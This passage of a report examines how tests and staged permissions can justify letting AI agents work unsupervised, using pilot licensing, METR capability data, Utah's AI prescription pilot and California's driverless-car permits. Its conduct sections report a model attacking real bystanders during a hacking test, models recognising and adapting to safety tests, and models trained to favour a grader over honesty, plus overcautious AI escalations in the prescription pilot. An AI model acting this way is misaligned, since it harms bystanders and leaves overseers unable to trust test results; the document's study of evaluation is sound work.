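A track record is much less useful once an agent's model, tools or customers change. A company can still test the new version before relying on it, as an examiner tests Denise's student Luc before he gets his licence. Luc's test is a single flight, and if he passes he can fly without an instructor from then on. Whether a test could also justify letting an AI agent work unsupervised depends on why one flight is enough for Luc.

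### Why a short flight test is enough for a pilot

The examiner sees Luc do a few exercises, such as recovering from a stall. The test leaves out most of what he will meet as a pilot, such as other airports, stronger winds or a sick passenger. The examiner uses knowledge of how people fly to judge how Luc would handle these. Someone who can recover smoothly from a stall over one town can do it over another. People's flying also tends to get worse gradually. A student near the limit of his ability usually lets his altitude wander or answers the radio late before he does anything dangerous, so a weak pilot is unlikely to look good for the whole test.

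The examiner also has evidence from before the test. Luc has flown at least 35 hours, and an instructor who knows him has certified that he is ready, so the test mostly confirms the instructor's judgment.

Luc knows the examiner is watching, so he probably flies more carefully than he will on a weekend flight two years later. That does little harm, because he can't fake a stall recovery, and the test still shows that he can meet the standard. Whether he keeps to it afterwards depends partly on his wish to stay alive, since he will be in the aeroplane. A company can't count on a similar motive in an agent that sends payments.

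### The objection to treating an agent as a trainee

The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024 by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, has "Avoid Personification" as one of its principles and tells engineers to treat AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human". AI malfunctions in different ways from the people whose jobs it takes over, and a pilot who thinks of it as a colleague may expect it to fail as a colleague would. The FAA is also concerned that calling an AI system a copilot obscures who is responsible for what it does, normally the people who design and maintain it. The roadmap even avoids the phrase "trust in AI".

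The point about malfunctions is a good argument against a short test. If an agent can draft a difficult contract and then misread a simple date, an examiner can't rely on experience with people to predict from the tested tasks how it will do on the untested ones.

It is a weaker argument against giving autonomy in stages, because the same roadmap recommends introducing AI step by step. Engineers would first gain experience with experimental aircraft, small drones, and functions whose failure would have only minor effects, then move on to more critical functions. This plan requires evidence about the particular system at each step and people who remain responsible for it, but it doesn't require anyone to think of the software as a trainee. Denise takes over some responsibility from her supervisor when she reaches Class 3, whereas an agent takes on none when a company upgrades it.

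The FAA also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed while in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Engineers can test a fixed system before release and retest each new version. They can't do that for a system that changes as it works, so the FAA still treats such systems as a research topic. An agent that runs on a fixed model but saves notes between tasks has features of both.

The FAA was writing about aircraft equipment, but its advice leads to a sensible rule for testing agents that take instructions in ordinary language. Tests should directly measure whatever an examiner would normally infer about a person. For an agent, that includes at least how hard a task it can do, how consistently it can do it, and how it behaves when breaking a rule would help.

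### Capability

The best-known measure of how hard a task an agent can do is METR's "time horizon". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. METR then has an agent try each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% success rate.

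Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file, which METR's page last recorded as updated in May 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
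| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

Which model looks better can depend on the success rate used to compare them. Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. Both rankings are uncertain because the estimates are rough. The 95% range for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

Metavert considers the 80% figure more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review, but an agent that fails one task in five is hardly ready for that. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

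The published figures do give a rough idea of how short those tasks would be. METR's curve is a logistic one. If it is fitted to the logarithm of the task's length, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

where h is the 50% horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For the early Claude Mythos Preview, h is 17.4 hours, and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours makes b about 0.8. The formula then gives a 99% chance of success for tasks of about three and a half minutes. That extends the curve far beyond what METR is willing to report, so the exact number means little. Still, a model that can often complete two days' work may be highly reliable only on very small jobs.

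A time horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can safely work alone. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that software can mark. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when their work is marked as a whole. The people who set the human times knew little about each project, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a new employee two hours, and someone who knew the project might need less.

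Capability tests can also run out of hard enough tasks, which isn't a problem for flight tests. Luc's examiner only has to find out whether he is above a minimum, but METR often wants to know the most a model can do, so it needs tasks the model fails. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, though it sometimes misread detailed instructions and made poor choices in open-ended research. METR considers time horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

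### Consistency

An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs has about a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). To raise that chance to 95%, it would have to succeed in about 99.4% of runs.

This calculation assumes that runs are independent, but agents with the same 90% average can spread their errors differently across tasks. Suppose a company tests two agents on ten kinds of refund. The erratic agent handles each kind correctly nine times in ten, while the patchy agent always handles nine kinds correctly and always gets the tenth wrong. Both average 90%. If the company picks one of the ten kinds at random and runs it eight times, the erratic agent gets all eight right 43% of the time and the patchy agent 90% of the time.

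The patchy agent is much easier to use because the company can let it handle nine kinds of refund alone and have people handle the tenth. The erratic agent has no kind of refund that it can safely handle alone. If the company runs each test task only once, it may not be able to tell which agent it has.

METR's repeated runs suggest that agents are consistent on some tasks and inconsistent on others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all six runs on fewer than 2% of them.

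Six runs are too few to show that an agent will always succeed. An agent that gets a task right 90% of the time has a 53% chance of succeeding six times out of six. After six successes in six runs, the 95% lower confidence bound on the agent's success rate is only 61%. A company that wants to let an agent do a task unsupervised needs many more runs of that task, varying details such as the customer's wording and the order of the documents.

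A company can test an agent a thousand times from the same starting point, using a fresh copy each time. An examiner can't do this with Luc, because he learns from each attempt at a manoeuvre. The limit for agents is the work of running and marking the tests. METR says its roughly 1,000 runs for one model should take about a day, but usually take one to two weeks because staff have to fix broken tasks and check whether the agent cheated.

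### Conduct

An agent can be capable and consistent and still do things nobody wants, so AI laboratories also test how their models behave when given the chance to break a rule, deceive someone or go beyond their instructions. They publish many of the results in a "system card", a report that accompanies a new model.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the system card that Anthropic published in November 2026. The card covers impossible tasks, cheating during training, attempts to escape a sandbox, honesty, bias in the model's own favour, and publishing harmful content in public software collections. It also includes an automated audit of the model's behaviour, an examination of its internal workings, and an account of what it did when Anthropic's staff tried it out. Luc's flight test has no real equivalent to most of this. His examiner would notice if he took off without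 permission, but doesn't set up a situation to tempt him.

Such tests can reveal serious faults. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a July test of Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. The model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, through software they might use. In simulated repeats, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were part of the simulation.

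The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. An examiner can learn something about a student pilot by asking what he would do in an emergency, but this model's answers were a poor guide to what it did. This supports the FAA's warning about treating AI like a person. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were most pronounced in Mythos 5.

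They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This is sound advice for anyone deciding on an upgrade, because an agent that attacks people it believes are simulated may one day mistake real people for simulated ones, as this one did. Good behaviour is harder to interpret.

### When the model suspects a test

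AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. AISI found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of its conduct), as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to measure how considering that it might be in a test affects a model's choices. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal states to review transcripts from the automated audit, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with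 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

As cheema points out, these figures don't show whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A model may follow a rule because it suspects that someone is checking, so the test makes it look too good. It may also act recklessly because it thinks the whole situation is a simulation, as Mythos 5 often did, and then the test could make it look worse than it would be in ordinary work.

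Suppose a model breaks no rules in 1,000 conduct tests, but in 960 of them it considers that it might be in a test. If the suspicion made no difference to its behaviour, the upper confidence bound on its rate of bad behaviour is about 0.3%. If the suspicion was always enough to make it behave well, only the other 40 tests show how it acts when it suspects nothing, and the bound is about 7%. The company can't tell which bound applies by running more tests of the same kind.

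Even experts who know the tests in detail can disagree about what the results show. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but they disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated.

Testers could make the tests harder to recognize. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises software developers to use realistic data and realistic responses from tools, because inconsistencies can reveal a test. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, so it doesn't rely on fixed tests alone. A company that plans to use an agent can easily make its tests more realistic by drawing on its own past cases. But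 if models improve at spotting tests as quickly as testers improve at disguising them, the uncertainty about test results will remain.

A company would learn more by comparing a model's conduct in matched situations that differ only in how much they look like tests. If the model breaks a rule in 1% of the obvious tests and 5% of the disguised ones, the company can estimate how much the appearance of a test changes the model's behavior, and can plan on the 5% figure. If the rates are the same in a large sample, the results of ordinary tests are more credible.

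### Models that learn to please the grader

A model can also behave well in tests because of what it learned in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers want the model to learn the task, but it may instead learn to produce whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards the right things, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it learned.

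Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish a model that follows its grader from one that follows its developer. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other said the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had promised to be honest and could finish only by breaking the promise. The copy trained to believe that the developer preferred honesty should break the promise less often than the other copy if the model follows only its developer's preferences, and more often if it follows the grader.

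Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. A late version broke a promise 87% of the time when documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 between the two versions.

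Across 14 coding tests about harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, the models also sided more with the grader as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied between tests. Behaviour changed comparatively little during training when the documents instead set users against developers. This suggests that the models became more sensitive to graders in particular, and hadn't just learned the documents better.

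The released version of o3 had safety training, so the 87% isn't an estimate of how often a product breaks its promises. The researchers also had to give the models false beliefs, and the promise test covers a single situation. But the result shows how a model could score well in a conduct test and behave differently later. Højmark and colleagues argue that good scores don't show whether a model shares its developers' aims or acts only to satisfy the grader.

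The difference would matter most when Canada's system removes supervision. A Class 3 instructor no longer has a supervisor to please, but still has a pilot's reasons to be careful with students and an aeroplane. If an agent behaves well only because it expects to be checked, it has less reason to behave well when checks become less frequent. A company can reduce this risk by continuing to check a random sample of the agent's work after an upgrade, with nothing in a task to show whether it will be checked.

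Reading the model's written reasoning helps, but it misses some cases. In the tests of the two o3 versions, the models wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to suit the grader in 39–42%. Some models also recognized that they were being tested. In one example, which the researchers selected as an illustration, a model chose what users wanted because it expected graders to reward that choice.

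### What a pass is worth

A test can give good evidence that an agent can't do something. If a model fails a task in hundreds of attempts, with good tools and plenty of time, it probably can't do the task reliably in ordinary use. This holds only if the testers make a serious effort and the model is trying to succeed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes.

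Confidence that a leading model is safe sometimes rests on evidence that it can't do the harm in question. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that an earlier model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence that the model wasn't capable enough.

Evidence that an agent can't do something dangerous is reassuring only until it can. A student pilot who can't yet start the engine won't crash, but that is no reason to let him fly alone once he can start it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July had been low. It also said that the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold for automating research. An upgrade in autonomy that depends on what an agent can't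 do should therefore lapse when a more capable model replaces the old one, even if the new model passes every conduct test.

Tests are also useful for finding serious faults, since one clear case of an agent attacking a bystander or inventing a receipt is enough to reveal the problem. They can also enforce a minimum standard for a defined job. For refunds, the company could collect past cases of each kind, including disputes, decide the correct results in advance, and require the agent to pass every category separately. About 300 varied cases in a category without an error would support a failure rate below 1% for that category. Any payment to the wrong person would end the test, much as a candidate for an instructor rating fails if the examiner has to step in to keep the flight safe.

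An agent that passes the test has earned a supervised trial, as Denise did when she qualified for Class 4. The test is weak evidence about failures that happen once in 100,000 refunds, requests unlike any in the sample, and how the agent will behave when nothing indicates that it is being checked. It also covers only the configuration the company tested. A laboratory's system card describes a model, but the customer adds instructions, tools and data that the laboratory never saw.

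### Who should examine

Luc's examiner normally hasn't trained him and must report the result to Transport Canada, pass or fail. Outside evaluators of AI models work under much weaker conditions, as METR's recent work with Anthropic shows.

- **September 2026.** METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 without payment. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved.
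- **October 2026.** Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of that report for METR. They worked entirely from Anthropic's internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.
- **November 2026.** METR had much greater access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could disclose that this had happened and share its main conclusions about risk.

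Even limited outside review can catch mistakes. In its May review, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the company's report.

The redactions in November suggest that evaluators who see the best evidence may be less free to publish it. Canada's system suggests a way around this, because a flight test report goes to the authority that grants the licence and can influence its decision without being public. An AI evaluator could give its full findings to a regulator, or to a customer bound by a confidentiality agreement, and publish a shorter version. The developer would have no power to change the full findings.

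Evaluators also want to start testing earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version just before release come too late, because a model can do harm inside the company while it is still in development. Apollo, which tests AI models, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. It has an interest in this proposal, since it is taking steps to become such an evaluator. But METR reached a similar view. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), it considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than an assessment of each model at release.

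Evaluators who work inside a company for months may adopt its views. Somebody would need to check them, as Transport Canada checks its industry examiners. One way would be to give the evaluators a model with a planted fault and see whether they find it.

Most companies that use agents will never hire an evaluator like METR. They can still have someone other than the agent's builders choose the test cases, and keep those cases from the supplier so that nobody can tune the agent to them. Student pilots know the exercises in advance, which is harmless because practising a forced landing makes them better at forced landings, but an agent tuned to 300 known refund cases may have learned to handle only those 300.

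## Staged permission in practice for prescribing and driving

Utah and California let machines do work that used to require a licensed person, and both states increase the machines' autonomy in stages. In Utah, an AI system from Doctronic has handled prescription renewal requests since January 2026. In California, companies need a series of permits before their cars can carry the public without a human driver. Officials in both states have to decide when a machine has done enough supervised work to continue with less supervision.

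### The Doctronic agreement

A patient proves their identity online and sends a photo of the pill bottle or its label. Doctronic's AI checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. It either recommends the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a clinician has already prescribed the drug and it is on a list of about 190 common medicines. The AI can't change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

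Normally only a licensed professional may authorize a prescription renewal. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division won't enforce certain rules against Doctronic for 12 months, including the ban on unlicensed practice. Patients keep their right to sue. The agreement, which all parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title, has three phases.

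| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | When they review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal decision | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision | Afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

Two news reports describe the phases differently from the signed text, though the director of the state's AI office can amend the plan in writing. Fortune (2026) described a first phase of 250 renewals for each category of medicine, with a 10% check after that. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also gives 10% as the share that doctors will check in phase two.

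The difference matters because the list covers at least nine classes of medicine, from heart drugs to contraceptives. Reviewing 250 renewals in each class would take more than 2,000 reviews. A total of 250 patients averages little more than one patient per drug, although some patients renew several. The AI could leave phase one before a doctor had reviewed any renewals of some drugs on the list.

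The move from phase one to phase two most closely matches a flight instructor's move from Class 4 to Class 3, because the AI's decisions take effect without anyone's approval for the first time. Utah's step carries less risk than a student's first solo flight, which nobody can correct afterward. A doctor still reviews every case, and someone who spots a mistake the next day can phone the patient, who may have taken only a pill or two.

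Phase three relies much more on the AI. Suppose it renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and two of them are dangerous. Doctors who review a random 10% would see a dangerous one about every five months, or about every ten months if they review 5%. Pharmacists are a second safeguard. The company must tell them when an AI renewed a prescription, and they can refer it to a doctor, but they haven't heard the patient's answers.

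### No published pass mark

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase but sets no targets. In phase one, the company must measure how often the AI approves a request, how often doctors agree with the AI, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy without a technical problem. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a human doctor, and phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed.

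Read literally, the agreement moves the AI to phase two after patient 250, whatever the results. But the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) promises that phase two won't begin until the AI has shown "consistent safety", which it doesn't define. The state can also end the agreement at any time and for any reason, so Doctronic couldn't insist on moving to phase two.

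Officials can therefore hold the AI back for unforeseen reasons, but nobody outside the state government can tell what result would be too poor. The agreement doesn't specify, for example, whether the AI should be stopped if doctors agree with it in only 85% of cases. The approval rate is especially hard to use without a target, because it rises both when the AI gets better at recognizing safe cases and when it gets careless.

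Doctronic had some evidence before the trial, as Denise did when she qualified for Class 4. In its proposal, the company cites a study comparing its AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan was consistent with the doctor's in 99.2%. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. The consultations also differed from the renewals in the trial, because urgent care mostly involves new problems, while a renewal depends on whether an existing treatment is still right.

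### The first five months

The state published results in May 2026, when the pilot was still in phase one. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a recent lab result, about the rest. A second doctor then reviewed those cases. At least one of the two doctors found the decision appropriate in 97% of all the recommended renewals.

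Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give its size. If it had been 250 cases, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals. The first doctor would have questioned about 16 of them, and about five would have satisfied neither doctor. With five out of 180, the true rate of renewals that satisfy neither doctor could be nearly 6%.

The 97% figure is also biased in the AI's favor. The second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the approved renewals, they would probably have questioned some of those too. If they had questioned 6% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 86% of the AI's recommendations.

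A fairer comparison is how often doctors agree with one another. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide deck for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed among themselves. That is a good result for a task where competent people differ, but it only measures agreement, and doctors who work from the same incomplete information can all agree on the wrong answer.

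The reviewers could miss the same problems as the AI because they judged each renewal on the information it had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a fainting spell and the AI didn't ask about one, the reviewer wouldn't know about it either. A Canadian supervisor avoids this problem by checking the student directly.

The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, which benefits from a high rate of agreement. Their judgements may still be right, but they had a conflict of interest. Canada limits examiners' testing of their own students to guard against the same conflict. Utah has since started an independent review, and the slides list outside validation of the company's data among the improvements to the pilot.

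Doctors agreed with 69% of the AI's escalations for clinical reasons and thought the other 31% were overcautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state as calling overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, and reports that officials aren't in a hurry to reduce it.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more, which would get some patients their medicine sooner. But tuning changes the AI's configuration for borderline cases, where the existing results are least informative because the AI used to leave those decisions to a doctor. Regular updates are expected under the agreement, and they don't restart the count of 250 patients. TechTarget reports a similar warning from Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, that a vendor may change a tool substantially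 after its adoption with less scrutiny than it got at first.

There is less information about harm than about agreement between the AI and doctors. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. Doctronic had rated the risk in each disagreement between the AI and a doctor, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who attacked the system found weaknesses, but the state thought these were unlikely to hurt ordinary users. The state also didn't have good evidence of benefits yet, because it had put off most of those measurements until later phases.

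One would expect no reported incidents in phase one, when a doctor could stop any bad renewal. Harm could also go unreported, because Doctronic only has to report harm from a renewal if it becomes aware of it, and a patient who has a bleed two months later may never connect it with the renewal, or may tell only a hospital.

### The licensing board's objection

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state, complained that it had heard of the agreement only after the fact. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision because someone has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether the drug still works and whether it now conflicts with another drug.

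The state refused the next day. Officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, the state had adopted many of the suggested safeguards, and a doctor was already approving every renewal. They also invited the board to review the data and future proposals.

The last of those reasons is a good answer to fears about phase one, but not to the board's main objection, which was to an AI renewing prescriptions on its own, because phase two removes the approval that made the pilot safe enough to continue. The state could only answer that objection with evidence of how the AI would perform unsupervised, and it had very little in April.

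The dispute was also about who should judge. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in July, reported that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the board, felt that officials had given its members no say. Fierce Healthcare later reported that the AI office and the board had formed a joint working group. The state's slides also name an advisory group of clinicians, researchers and policy experts, which includes Mello.

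### New conditions during the trial

The most useful changes to the pilot came from people who examined the list of drugs. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, the AI office took up concerns that members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised in public, and proposed different rules for different medicines:

- **Flecainide**, which treats irregular heartbeat, should come off the list, along with similar drugs.
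- **Blood thinners** should require questions about bleeding before every renewal, current lab results, a doctor's visit at about 90 days and a review twice a year after that.
- **Prednisone**, a steroid, should require a doctor's visit at 60 days and then every three months if the patient takes it long term. The AI shouldn't renew short courses at all.
- **Chlorthalidone**, a blood pressure drug, should require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at 90 days.

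The later slides confirm that one drug had come off the list and that the state had clarified the process for certain others.

These proposals resemble the way hospitals trust trainee doctors with one task at a time. They couldn't have come from an overall agreement rate of 91%, because that figure can hide poor handling of a single drug. If only two of the first 250 patients took flecainide, the AI could have handled the drug badly with little effect on the overall rate. The memorandum also describes the original list as excluding drugs that need routine lab monitoring, yet it includes lab tests for several of the listed drugs. Experts had reviewed the list before launch, but it still needed correcting four months later.

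The same memorandum discusses what patient information the AI can get. A pharmacy database shows which prescriptions a patient has filled, but it may not show that a hospital has since stopped one of the drugs or that a blood test found kidney damage. The office considered requiring access to the patient's medical record or a video visit with a doctor, recommending them, or leaving things as they were. It chose to recommend them and to have Doctronic record why patients decline.

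Its main argument was that ordinary care often falls short of the stricter standard. Doctors covering for colleagues approve batches of refills without studying each patient's record, and Utah pharmacists can issue an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own file. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, so a strict rule might exclude the people with the most to gain. The office admitted that the comparison is weakened by the fact that a pharmacist or emergency doctor at least sees the patient. The pilot also deals only with long-term illness, where an up-to-date record matters most.

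The office also found a problem with Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the waiver removed and the cap lifted for renewals under the pilot. A company that doesn't expect to pay for its AI's mistakes has less reason to wait before reducing supervision.

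### Utah's newer pilots

Doctronic's co-founders had told Fortune that tens of thousands of Utah patients might use the system in its first year, but seven months after launch it was still in phase one. Either few patients had signed up or officials wanted more evidence before moving on, and it's unclear from the published information which. The 12-month agreement took effect when it was signed in October 2025, so it expired in October 2026 unless the state granted the one extension allowed, of up to a year.

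By then Utah had approved other systems. In March 2026 it signed an agreement with Legion Health, whose AI can renew certain psychiatric prescriptions. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes limits much like Doctronic's, under which the AI cannot prescribe controlled drugs, start new treatments or change doses.

Three more pilots followed in October. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), they cover first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Vaidya reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) that all three could eventually provide care without human review. Stevens reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026) that the state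 has brought in outside evaluators for this round. Using outside evaluators addresses one of the main weaknesses of Doctronic's first results.

The acne pilot widens the scope of what an AI may do in Utah. A renewal starts from a decision a clinician has already made, whereas Nolla Health's AI has to decide whether someone should begin treatment. Doctronic's record is at most indirect evidence about that decision. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that Nolla's AI has to go through its own three stages of physician review.

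Officials had about 40 more proposals to consider when they prepared their slides for the licensing board. The slides list four ways the state might regulate medical AI in the long run, one of which is modelled on how doctors qualify. An AI would first go through training, with an evaluation by the federal Food and Drug Administration, and then a state-monitored "digital residency". After that, the licensing division would police it like any other practitioner. This is close to Canada's instructor classes, but the slides don't include criteria for completing the residency.

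### California's permits for driverless cars

California has licensed self-driving cars in stages for much longer. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began issuing permits for tests with a driver in 2014 and added the two driverless permits in 2018.

| Permit | What the company may do | What it must have or show |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Test on public roads with a trained person ready to take over | Insurance or other security of $5 million, and a training programme for its drivers |
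| Driverless testing | Test with nobody in the driver's seat | Earlier tests in conditions like those on the road, a remote link to the car, and a plan for dealing with police and firefighters |
| Deployment | Offer the cars for public use | Test results that satisfy the company itself that the cars are safe, and a recorder that stores data about collisions |

A robotaxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers and charge them. The company specifies the areas, speeds, weather and other conditions its cars can handle, and the permit covers only those. California therefore controls scope and supervision separately, like a hospital that lets a trainee work alone on some wards.

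The 2018 rules set no minimum mileage or maximum number of crashes. The company certifies that its cars are ready, and the DMV decides whether to accept the evidence. In April 2025 the DMV proposed requiring companies to test ordinary cars for 50,000 miles, and heavy trucks for 500,000 miles, before applying for the next permit.

Even if a car drove those 50,000 miles without injuring anyone, its true injury rate could still be about 60 per million miles, nearly 80 times the rate for human drivers that Kalra and Paddock used. The proposed minimum would ensure that a company had some experience, but the evidence of safety would have to come from elsewhere.

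Companies must report collisions to the DMV within ten days. Under the 2018 rules, companies testing cars must also report each year how often the automated system disengaged or a test driver took over. This count is a poor measure of safety because a careful driver who takes over early raises it, and a company can lower it by testing on easy roads. The 2025 proposal would replace the annual count with more specific reports, including reports on cars that stop and block traffic.

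### The Cruise suspension

The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if a company's cars pose an unreasonable risk to the public. In October 2023 it did this to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors that ran robotaxis in San Francisco.

Cruise had held a deployment permit since 2021, and in August 2023 the state let it charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour. About a week later, one of its cars collided with a fire engine. While the DMV investigated, it asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night. The smaller fleet limited the possible harm without stopping the service.

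On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. A human driver in the Cruise car's place might also have hit her, but almost any would have realized that someone was under the car. The automated system misclassified the event as a side collision and followed its usual rule of moving out of traffic.

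DMV officials met with Cruise the next day, but learned only later, from another government agency, that the car had moved again. Cruise maintained that it had shown them the whole video. On 24 October the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars weren't safe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

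The DMV left Cruise's first permit in place, so the company could still test with a driver in the car. In effect, the DMV moved Cruise back to the supervised stage. Canada's rules for instructors whose students fail too often don't include a return to supervision.

Cruise's cars had driven millions of driverless miles before the crash, but those miles were weak evidence about an event this unusual. The DMV also relied heavily on Cruise for information about the event itself. Utah has the same weakness as long as most of its data comes from Doctronic. Canada avoids it by having examiners report the flight test results.

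### Waymo's safety record

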